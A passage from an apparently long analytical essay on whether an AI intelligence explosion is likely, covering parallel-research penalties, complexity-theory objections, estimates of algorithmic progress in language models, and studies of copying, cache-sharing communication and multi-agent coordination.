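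Past progress in AI reveals little about λ by itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the equation

rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how progress already made affects further progress, and below 1 it means that each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If algorithms and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, then

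growth of *A* ÷ growth of *F* = λ/(1 − φ).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates this ratio from growth rates, but different causes can produce the same ratio. A ratio of 1.25 fits λ = 0.5 with φ = 0.6, where extra researchers get in one another's way but ideas only slowly become harder to find. It also fits λ = 1 with φ = 0.2, where researchers work perfectly well in parallel but ideas quickly become harder to find. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, therefore assumes a value for λ and uses the ratio to work out the other exponent.

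Even the ratio is hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates it at 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data. The 90% intervals are 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

A single value of λ may also fail to describe both small and large changes. At λ = 0.4, a laboratory that grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 makes progress 2.5 times as fast, which is believable. The same value implies that 1,000 researchers achieve only 16 times as much as one person working alone, which is much less believable. The penalty is probably mild for the first few researchers, who can divide up obviously separate tasks, and grows as the team does. If so, an estimate of λ from human laboratories would overstate the gain from a sudden increase to millions of AI researchers.

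### Could the penalty prevent an explosion?

A constant λ can greatly slow an explosion without preventing it. Solomonoff's model assumes no penalty and reaches infinite growth after about 11 years. If computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to *c*^λ instead of *c*, where *c* is the size of the research community, λ = 0.5 delays infinite growth to about 18 years and λ = 0.2 to about 36. The model still reaches infinite growth for any λ above zero, because cheaper computing keeps adding researchers faster than the penalty can offset them. Solomonoff did not allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

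Forethought's model does account for the penalty on parallel research. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and the penalty affects how much less. A lower λ means a more severe penalty. If *r* stayed at 1.2, Forethought's median estimate, the time for each doubling would halve after 20 doublings at λ = 0.6, but only after 60 at λ = 0.2. Twenty doublings are already a millionfold improvement, and Forethought expects *r* to fall as software nears its limits. With a severe penalty, progress might therefore never become much faster than it was at the start.

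In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) objects to a constant λ because it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because people have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell's view that adding researchers can speed up progress only so much is closer to Amdahl's than to that of the economists who use λ.

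In his view, the ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together. An accurate simulation of the factory would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents does the same for AI research. Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

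1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research, so an explosion happens much as the standard models predict.
2. The ceiling rises more slowly than the supply of research but faster than technology as a whole, so an explosion happens more slowly.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, so automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

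Past growth rates cannot distinguish these cases, because the ceiling has probably seldom mattered while researchers were scarce. If *r* has been below 1, software alone should not cause an explosion in any of the three cases. If it has been above 1, whether software alone causes one depends on how fast the ceiling rises, which Trammell says has "barely been studied". He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, so his argument is mainly a reason to doubt forecasts of its timing.

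Trammell also lists ways in which automation could speed up research without adding more researchers. AI systems could become more intelligent, or better at choosing which ideas to pursue. Copies of one model currently share the same blind spots, but he expects developers to make them more varied eventually.

To measure how much extra copies add, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as reducing the time needed to train a small language model, and a fixed period to work on it. The fixed period helps separate the effect of crowding from that of using up easy ideas. If ten thousand agents achieved hardly more than a hundred, even with better tools for coordination, this would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by the number of copies, but not against one driven by faster or more intelligent researchers.

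### AI since 2012

The recent history of AI is the best large-scale test of whether parallel power can take the place of serial speed. In 2012, years after clock speeds levelled off, a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics processors, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By 2024, developers were using tens of thousands of such chips to train a single model. At 4.2-fold growth a year, the computing power used in the largest training runs increases about 1,300-fold in five years, while single-thread performance, growing at 22% a year, increases less than threefold.

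Progress in AI sped up after serial processor speeds levelled off, which is strong evidence that a plateau in serial speed does not prevent rapid progress in AI. The evidence is weaker on Sotala's criterion, which concerns a mind that already has as much parallel power as a human brain. For most of this period, AI systems were far less capable than people, and nobody knows exactly when a computer has as much parallel power as a brain.

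Researchers also changed their methods to suit the hardware. Many earlier language models read their training text one word at a time, so they could not process later words until they had finished the earlier ones. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process every word of a training passage at once, and it soon replaced the older models. This qualifies Amdahl's law, because a new method can turn serial work into parallel work. But it also means that today's methods are the ones that did well on parallel chips. Nobody may have developed some useful methods that need long chains of steps, because processors never became fast enough to run them.

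For some calculations, nobody has found a parallel method. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating this a billion times. Someone who knows the factors of the fixed number can take a shortcut, but otherwise each squaring needs the previous result, so a million processors finish little sooner than one. Cryptographers use this calculation to make puzzles that nobody should be able to solve before a certain time.

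Some AI research is work of this kind. Trammell points out that experiments have "serial depth", because many of the calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow a laboratory to run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Discoveries may also have to come one after another. To find out, researchers could take a long series of past improvements to a training method and test which work on their own and which work only in combination with earlier ones. If most work on their own, a large group of AI researchers could have found most of them at about the same time. If most depend on earlier improvements, the group would have had to find them in sequence, and most of its members would have had little to add.

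## Is there room for better algorithms, and are they getting harder to find?

The number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel matters only if there are better methods left for them to find. According to Sotala's list, digital minds would gain nothing from better algorithms if the brain's own algorithms, its methods of handling information, were already perfect. Few people would call them perfect, since cheap calculators do arithmetic far better than brains and programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go. XiXiDu objected that evolution never selected people for such tasks. Evolution did select people for learning language, and the brain still does this with far less data than programs need. A child learns a language after hearing at most a few hundred million words, while developers train large language models on trillions.

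There could be enormous room for better algorithms and still no intelligence explosion, if each improvement took too much research to find. It is therefore more useful to measure how fast algorithms improve and how much research each improvement takes than to ask whether they are close to perfect.

### The argument from P and NP

Wallace wrote that, assuming P ≠ NP, better algorithms are intrinsically difficult to find, and neither people nor computers will ever find them easily.

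P is the class of problems, such as sorting a list of names, that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly, whether or not it can find one as quickly. Suppose a manager must make 100 yes-or-no decisions about who works when, under a long list of rules such as "if Anna works on Monday, then Ben or Carla must work on Tuesday". A computer can check a finished rota in a moment. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rotas, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all.

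This is an example of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly, and such a method would lead to fast solutions for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Looking for an algorithm is a similar search. Running a proposed program on a set of tests is easy, but finding a short program that passes them all is hard. If P equalled NP in a practical way, computers could find such programs quickly, and Wallace conceded that this would defeat his argument.

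But if P ≠ NP is true, it has been true throughout the history of computing, including decades in which people improved algorithms very quickly. It limits people and machines alike, and we can't infer from it how close either is to the limit. One of Wallace's readers said he would bet his life against a dollar that P ≠ NP, but still didn't think it made an intelligence explosion difficult. A proof of P ≠ NP would be about equally likely whether or not a Singularity is coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

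The fullest reply to arguments of this kind is an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Branwen points to several gaps between a theorem about NP and a claim about what machines can achieve:

- The theorems usually concern the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. A planning program described in 2012 solved a SAT problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time taken to set it up.
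- An approximate answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is hard in the same way as SAT, but by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible length.
- Complexity classes ignore constant factors. A program that runs a thousand times as fast as another can belong to the same class.
- People can change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can still find its way if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

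Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity; they would "merely need to be smarter than us". A small advantage on each task may be enough if it compounds. Branwen's example is a chess program rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. By the rating formula, it would score about 94% in a single game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

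These replies refute the claim that complexity theory rules out a Singularity. They are much weaker evidence that better learning methods will be easy to find, because human researchers spent decades developing the route-planning and SAT programs that Branwen cites.

### If difficulty grows with the square

The technologist Ramez Naam, whose essays Branwen was answering, quantified the argument from difficulty. He assumed that designing a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of work, with intelligence measured as the ability to do AI research. An AI of intelligence 2 does 2 units of work in the time its makers took to do 1, so in that time it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only about 70% of its own level. Naam concluded that there would be no runaway progress.

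Branwen replied that an AI could always produce a mind 100% as intelligent as itself by copying its own program. Naam's calculation makes each designer start from nothing. If the AI starts from its own design, it needs to do only the additional work:

| Step | Work needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |
| From 2 to 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| From 3 to 4 | 16 − 9 = 7 | 7 ÷ 3 = 2.3 |
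| From 10 to 11 | 121 − 100 = 21 | 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1 |

Each step soon takes about two units of time, so intelligence grows at a nearly steady rate. It doesn't shrink, as Naam's figure implies it would, but it doesn't explode either, because each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and doubling intelligence isn't enough to make up for that.

Branwen's stronger objection is that Naam holds computing power fixed, when a successful AI could acquire more. He adds that neither Good nor Vinge required unlimited growth. Steady progress that continued past the human level would still produce superhuman machines, although people would have more time to respond.

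### Gains outside AI

One of Wallace's readers replied with the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published in 1977, challenging people to find its two prime factors. Early estimates put the time needed at a quadrillion years or more, and even with steady growth in computing power, the task seemed likely to take centuries. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after about eight months, using the quadratic sieve, a method that hadn't existed when the challenge appeared.

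Factoring probably isn't among the hardest problems in NP, so this result is compatible with P ≠ NP. It shows that an estimate based on present methods can be wrong by a huge factor. But progress has been uneven. Since researchers developed the number field sieve around 1990, nobody has found a method for ordinary computers whose running time grows more slowly with the length of the number, and 617-digit numbers still protect much of the internet.

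Sotala cited a larger gain from a report by President Obama's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times as fast at a standard production planning problem, cutting the calculation from 82 years to about a minute. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, which means the algorithms doubled in speed roughly once a year on average.

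That was a single benchmark, and later gains in the same field were smaller. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews an earlier comparison of programs from about 2001 with those of 2020. Better algorithms had made linear programming, the technique behind the production-planning result, 9 times as fast, and a harder variant, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, 50 times as fast. At those rates, speed doubled about every six years for the basic technique and every three and a half for the variant. The field seems to be running out of easy ideas, though the speed-ups leave out part of the progress. In a recent test set, 62% of the problems had once needed more than a day and now took 104 seconds on average.

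The same survey covers Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's study of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had hardly improved at all. So neither the yearly doubling in production planning nor the stagnation of the others can be generalized to all algorithms.

Wallace fell back on Amdahl's law. He argued that a new algorithm may transform one task, but if that task is 5% of a larger problem, the larger problem becomes only about 5% easier. A reader who worked in applied mathematics replied that many breakthroughs in his field had sped up the main part of a problem. Wallace said there is always a larger problem of which that problem is a small part, and the reader thought he was just changing the criterion. For AI, the value of a better algorithm depends on the goal. Halving the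 cost of training a model reduces one of a laboratory's largest expenses, but it does much less for a company waiting for permission to build a factory.

### How fast do AI methods improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. For image recognition, the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

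To measure progress in language models, Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Each result showed how well a model predicted the next token in a standard collection of text. They then fitted a formula in which the prediction error is

*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The formula treats better methods as if they added parameters and text, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015. The computing power needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of nearly 3 times a year.

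Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but the data don't directly show a gain that large. Developers also adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

A study from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind separates the two in another way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models differ in size but share the same methods, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computing power buys. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computing power grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the leading models, capability rose by a further 0.297 units a year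 that extra computing power did not explain. The saving in computing power is then

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times a year.

This figure is fragile because it rests on three families of four models each. The oldest Llama models imply a factor of 5 a year and the newest a factor of 20. The full range of estimates runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the Singularity Institute. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. Using a weighted average of the lines, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 60 a year. Using the median, it falls by a factor of 16. Taking other evidence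 into account, the paper predicts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

In an online discussion of the result with Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on the *Rosetta Stone* study, both sides accepted that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress. Readers gave reasons why 60 might be too high. Newer developers may tune their models to well-known tests. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, so they use less computing power in training but more for each answer, and the estimate counts only training.

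| Estimate | Models from | What it measures | Fall in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Leading models on 38 tests | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least training needed for each level | 16 to 60 times |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure leaves out everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as training it to reason. MIRI's estimate includes that later work, and it measures catch-up progress, which means matching a level that an earlier model has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can, for example, train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation). The *Rosetta Stone* study excludes distilled models for this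 reason.

An intelligence explosion depends mainly on progress at the frontier, because each generation of AI must be better than any before it. Fast catch-up progress shows that capable systems soon become cheap to train, which affects how widely they spread, but it is only indirect evidence that the best systems can keep improving.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

Some of the measured progress may come from growth in computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing known improvements on small models. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

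They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The advantage of the transformer grew with the size of the training run. It was about 8-fold for their weakest models and 29-fold for stronger ones. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the full set of improvements gave a gain of 3,360-fold, much closer to 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale:

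- Developers replaced LSTMs with transformers.
- Developers began to increase training text in step with model size, after earlier advice had led them to put too much of their computing power into larger models.

Suppose, for example, that a new method cuts the computing power needed for a small training run by a factor of two, and that this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in the run's size. On a run a million times larger, the factor is 128. Anyone who compared each year's models with the old method would record a 64-fold improvement as the runs grew, although nobody had found another new idea.

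The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large modern models with LSTMs, efficiency seemed to grow by 63% a year, but it didn't grow at all when they compared the same series with ordinary transformers.

If this is right, a shortage of chips or electricity would also slow the measured progress in algorithms. Methods that help only at large scale are also harder to discover, since a small experiment may not reveal them. Both points count against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI researchers improve their methods while the supply of chips stays fixed. They count less against one in which AI also speeds up chip production. A laboratory that already has enormous computers would also benefit immediately from a new design that works best at large scale.

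A serious weakness of the evidence is that the results for 2023 extend the curves by several orders of magnitude beyond experiments whose largest models had about 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the key difference between the curves by 25% either way. But they did not run experiments on training data, and they left out the reasoning models that appeared after 2023. They cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

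### How much research does each improvement take?

Progress can stay steady even as it gets harder, if more and more people work on it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate that research produces, divided by the number of researchers. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

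Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips, the source of the eighteen-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. They also found research productivity falling in farming and medicine. In the American economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 from its 1930s level, or about 5% a year.

Ideas were therefore getting harder to find almost everywhere they looked. An intelligence explosion, however, depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the progress made. For chips, research rose eighteen-fold over 43 years while the number of transistors doubled about every two years, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. As in the replies to Thorstad, if each doubling also doubled the research being done, progress would slow down only if that increase exceeded 100%. By this standard, the history of chips is encouraging for believers in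 an explosion, provided that doubling the transistors really could double the research.

For the economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of productivity makes the next doubling more than eight times as hard. If AI research followed the same pattern, self-improvement would soon become very slow.

Nobody has an equally good long series for AI. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress at several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of one, although their data could easily have missed a modest change. A steady rate is consistent with growing difficulty, because the field's resources grew rapidly over the same years. How rapidly depends on what counts as research effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months, then:

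| Growth in research effort per year | Extra research needed for each doubling |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16% |
| 100% | 59% |
| 320%, the growth in the largest training runs | 160% |

The first two rows might describe growth in the number of researchers. By either measure, ideas are getting harder to find too slowly to prevent an explosion. The last row treats computing power as the main input to research, and by that measure ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to prevent one. So the same record of progress supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether AI research is limited by people or by computing power for experiments. The returns to software research, *r*, express this comparison as a single number, but the earlier estimates for chess, vision and reinforcement learning were too uncertain to settle the question.

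### What future measurements would count against a Singularity?

In a good test, researchers would train a model each year with the same large computing budget and the best methods then known, and compare it with the previous year's model. This would avoid crediting new ideas with gains from bigger computers. The researchers would also need to record how much research went into each year's improvements, including research by AI systems.

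Suppose the gain from better algorithms at a fixed budget fell from several-fold a year to 20% or 30% while research effort grew tenfold. That would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion driven by software, because the extra research would have achieved very little. The same fall would be much weaker evidence if laboratories had cut their research budgets. Either way, it would be little evidence about whether superhuman machines are possible, or whether growth in hardware might produce them over several decades.

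A slowdown in the supply of chips would provide a natural experiment. If algorithmic progress slowed too, that would support Gundlach and colleagues' account and make an explosion confined to software look less likely. Progress at an unchanged rate would count against their account and make a software explosion more plausible.

A few years without a large improvement in algorithms would be weak evidence, because such improvements are rare. Gundlach and colleagues identify two in about a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in any three years is 55%. A gap of that length would be stronger evidence once AI systems were doing much of the research. With ten times the research effort and no parallel penalty, the chance of three years without a large improvement would be about 0.2%. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, ten times the effort brings only 2.5 times the progress,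 and the chance is 22%.

Measuring how much text a model needs would be the closest practical version of Sotala's original criterion. Models still need thousands of times as much as a child does, so the brain is evidence that better learning methods exist. If developers closed that gap but then failed for years to make models that need less than a child, despite much more research, the idea that the brain's methods are close to the best possible should be taken more seriously than it is now.

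## Do copied AI systems communicate and work together better than people?

A better method helps a group of researchers only after its discoverer shares it. People share what they know slowly, through papers, conversation and years of teaching. Digital minds might do it by copying files. Four entries on Sotala's list concern advantages of this kind: copying, transfer of skills, co-operation and communication. The copying advantage would fail if nobody could copy minds effectively or if extra copies soon added little. The other three would fail if digital minds did no better than people, or if people could catch up.

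### Copying a trained worker

Sotala cited estimates that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and a person usually needs two or three decades before doing productive work. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a 70-gigabyte file, which can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about six seconds.

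Sotala drew on Hanson's argument that owners would keep making copies until the wage another copy could earn fell to the cost of its hardware. If a copy costs a dollar an hour to run, its owner profits even when its work is worth only two dollars an hour. Copies could therefore take over much of the economy even if each one added far less than the last. For an intelligence explosion, the extra copies must also speed up research, and the parallel penalty limits that speedup.

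Wallace cited Mahoney's objection that some knowledge is specific to each job. Suppose an engineer needs 10,000 hours of general training and then 500 hours to learn one company's products. A copy of a trained engineer still needs the 500 hours, but copying saves about 95% of the training. If the company wants a thousand engineers, it can train one copy in the job and duplicate it. The objection is stronger for work in which every customer is different, but it is weak for AI research, since all the copies in a laboratory would use the same programs, chips and records of past experiments.

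### Passing on a skill

Suppose a company further trains one copy of a model to be good at tax law. The company can save the changes to the parameters in a file and add them to every other copy of the original model. No person can acquire a skill this way. But the file is useless to a model with a different design, because parameters in the same position have unrelated functions in the two models.

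Bostrom made the same point in the passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces. He imagined a billion copies of a program combining their records every hour, so that each knew what the others had just learned. This requires a standard format for memories, which he thought the first copies of human brains would lack. Language models of the same design share a format, but combining what they have learned is still difficult. If two copies train separately on different skills, adding both sets of changes to a third copy can damage both skills.

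Distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers, works between models with different designs. It takes computing power and may lose some of the original model's ability, but developers need to do it only once and can then copy the result, whereas a human teacher has to start again with each class. Textbooks and online courses have made teaching cheaper, but each student still has to spend hours learning, so they are poor evidence that people could pass on skills as efficiently as AI systems can.

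Copying also spreads the cost of the original training over every copy, so the advantage is greatest for skills that many copies will use.

### Text and internal states

Language models usually communicate in text. One model writes a message token by token, and the other must process it before replying. For each token, every layer of a model calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model stores and uses to process later tokens. These lists make up the key-value cache, which serves as a working memory of the text so far.

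Engineers can pass this cache from one model to another. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a method for copies of the same model. A program joins the first copy's cache to the cache holding the second copy's instructions, renumbers the positions to form one sequence, and has the second copy continue from there. Different models usually need a translator, a small extra network that converts one model's numbers into the other's.

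A cache holds far more data than a message. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information. With 80 layers and 2,048 stored numbers per layer, the cache for that one token holds about 164,000 numbers. This resembles the higher bandwidth that Sotala expected digital minds to have. However, the model calculated those numbers from text, and an identical copy given all the same text could recalculate them. Passing the cache between copies therefore mainly saves time, unless the alternative is a short summary that leaves something out.

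Several experiments in 2026 found large savings in time. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, combined the caches of different models by a weighted average, without training a translator. The second model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Accuracy rose by up to 8.6 percentage points, but only compared with the second model working alone. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, built a small translator for models that have read different material, and early experiments found it 8.5 times as fast as text. The method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) was also more accurate than text on all three benchmarks of the kind it had trained for, with all six pairs of models, and used less computation.

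If accuracy rises when one model sends another a message, that does not prove the second model used the message. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, checked this by replacing the message with one about an unrelated question. In one earlier system, communication had raised the score on a science test by 15.4 points, but swapping the message lowered it by only 0.4. Across five combinations of method and test, the swap never lowered the score by more than 0.6 points. Nearly all the gain had come from adding the communication system rather than from what the other model sent.

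Wu and colleagues then built a system in which the message did matter. The first model drafts an answer, and the second receives the first model's internal states from that draft. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a model with 8 billion parameters helped one with half a billion. Both models received the same question in the general knowledge test, but each received only part of the evidence in the other test.

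| Condition | General knowledge | Divided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 37.5 | 32.3 |
| Large model alone | 75.0 | 35.2 |
| Small model with the draft as text | 72.1 | 34.6 |
| Small model with internal states | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| Small model with states from another question | 36.4 | 15.1 |

Across all model pairs, sharing internal states scored an average of 5.9 points higher than sharing text when both models saw the same question, and 6.4 points higher when they had different evidence. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the translator had trained on science questions and the small model had no similar training in using text. On general knowledge, the two models sharing internal states also scored only three points higher than the large model alone. The result for divided evidence is more impressive, since neither model could do as well alone.

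In the divided-evidence test with the weakest sender, the receiver scored 32.3% alone, 21.9% with internal states and 13.2% with text. Internal states did less harm than text, but the receiver would have done better with neither. These experiments are good evidence that digital minds can communicate in a way people cannot, but the experiments used small models and short questions, and accuracy improved much less than speed.

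### One agent or several

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as running a program, receiving the result and then choosing again. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and form of organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave groups and single agents the same instructions, tools and total amount of reasoning.

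The groups took four forms. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and in the fourth, they had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The table compares the average results of these four forms with a single agent's.

| Task | Change in success compared with one agent |
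|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. A coordinator then combined their findings, and success rose from 35% to 63%. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object, in that order. Groups split even these few steps into separate jobs, such as researching the recipe and checking the supplies, and used much of their budget on messages.

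Across all tasks, the average effect of using a group was close to zero (−0.3%). Groups needed between 58% and 515% more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent. In the fitted formula, the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72, so doubling a large group more than triples the turns. Extrapolating the formula to ten agents gives about 157 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent.

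Groups tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Whether an agent reaches that threshold depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the ability of the model, so better models may still benefit from groups on harder tasks. An AI doing research would presumably work on problems that it usually fails to solve.

The comparison is limited as evidence about copying because it used a fixed budget. Every group had to share the reasoning that a single agent could have used alone, an average of only 4,800 tokens per trial. A laboratory that adds copies would usually add computing power too. Kim and colleagues tested whether dividing a small budget helps, and their results may not hold for large groups with large budgets.

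### When agents share a program

Software is a good test of co-operation because two pieces of code that each work alone can fail when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The agents work on separate copies, can send each other messages, and succeed only if the combined program passes the tests for both features. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent writing both features.

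The agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating. This made them less likely to edit the same lines in incompatible ways, but it did not significantly raise the number of working programs. In one case, the agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop may occur simply because more features have to work. If each agent adds one feature, and each feature succeeds or fails independently of the rest, the result for two agents implies success rates of about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so extra agents probably did make co-ordination harder.

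A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had similar problems. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues gave agents pairs of requests from different developers. In some pairs, both requests involved changing the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capitalization, while another wants the option to sort it in descending order. In other pairs, the requests were for separate parts that had to work together. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which both requests succeeded.

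| Arrangement | Competing requests | Connected parts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents at once, with the best message system | 32 | 77 |
| Two agents at once, each told to solve both requests | 56 | 83 |

The agents did not need much bandwidth. A request fits into a short message, and agents that received both requests did nearly as well as a single agent. When agents had to learn about each other's work through messages, they usually wrote about the right subjects, but they often read the messages too late, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. Exchanging internal states would not by itself fix these failures.

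Agents working one after the other were almost as successful as a single agent and cost little more. But by taking turns, they lost the time they could have saved by working simultaneously, which is the reason for using several agents. Messages also added a lot to the cost. For competing requests, agents using the best message system cost 2.23 times as much as one agent, compared with 1.17 times for two agents that did not communicate.

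Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs of requests that were likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often agents would interfere with each other in ordinary work. Sensible managers would also give closely connected jobs to one agent.

### Shared goals are not enough

Sotala expected identical minds to co-operate well because they could have identical goals. He cited the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why large groups of people often fail to serve their common interest. Suppose a contribution costs one member $10 and brings $1 to each of 100 members. The group gains $90, but the contributor loses $9, so a selfish member won't contribute. Copies that cared only about the group would contribute. Bostrom called a group of such copies a "copy clan".

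Wallace replied that some of the more interesting AI programs already used an internal market to divide resources among their parts, which suggested that neither machines nor people would have an advantage. He was right that a group with one goal still has to decide who does what. The coding experiments support him, because pairs of agents running the same model still produced incompatible programs when given requests that could both succeed. Removing selfishness would have solved few of their problems. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures and attributed 42% to agents that had been told their partner's plans but worked as if the partner's code would not exist, 32% to broken commitments, and the rest to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

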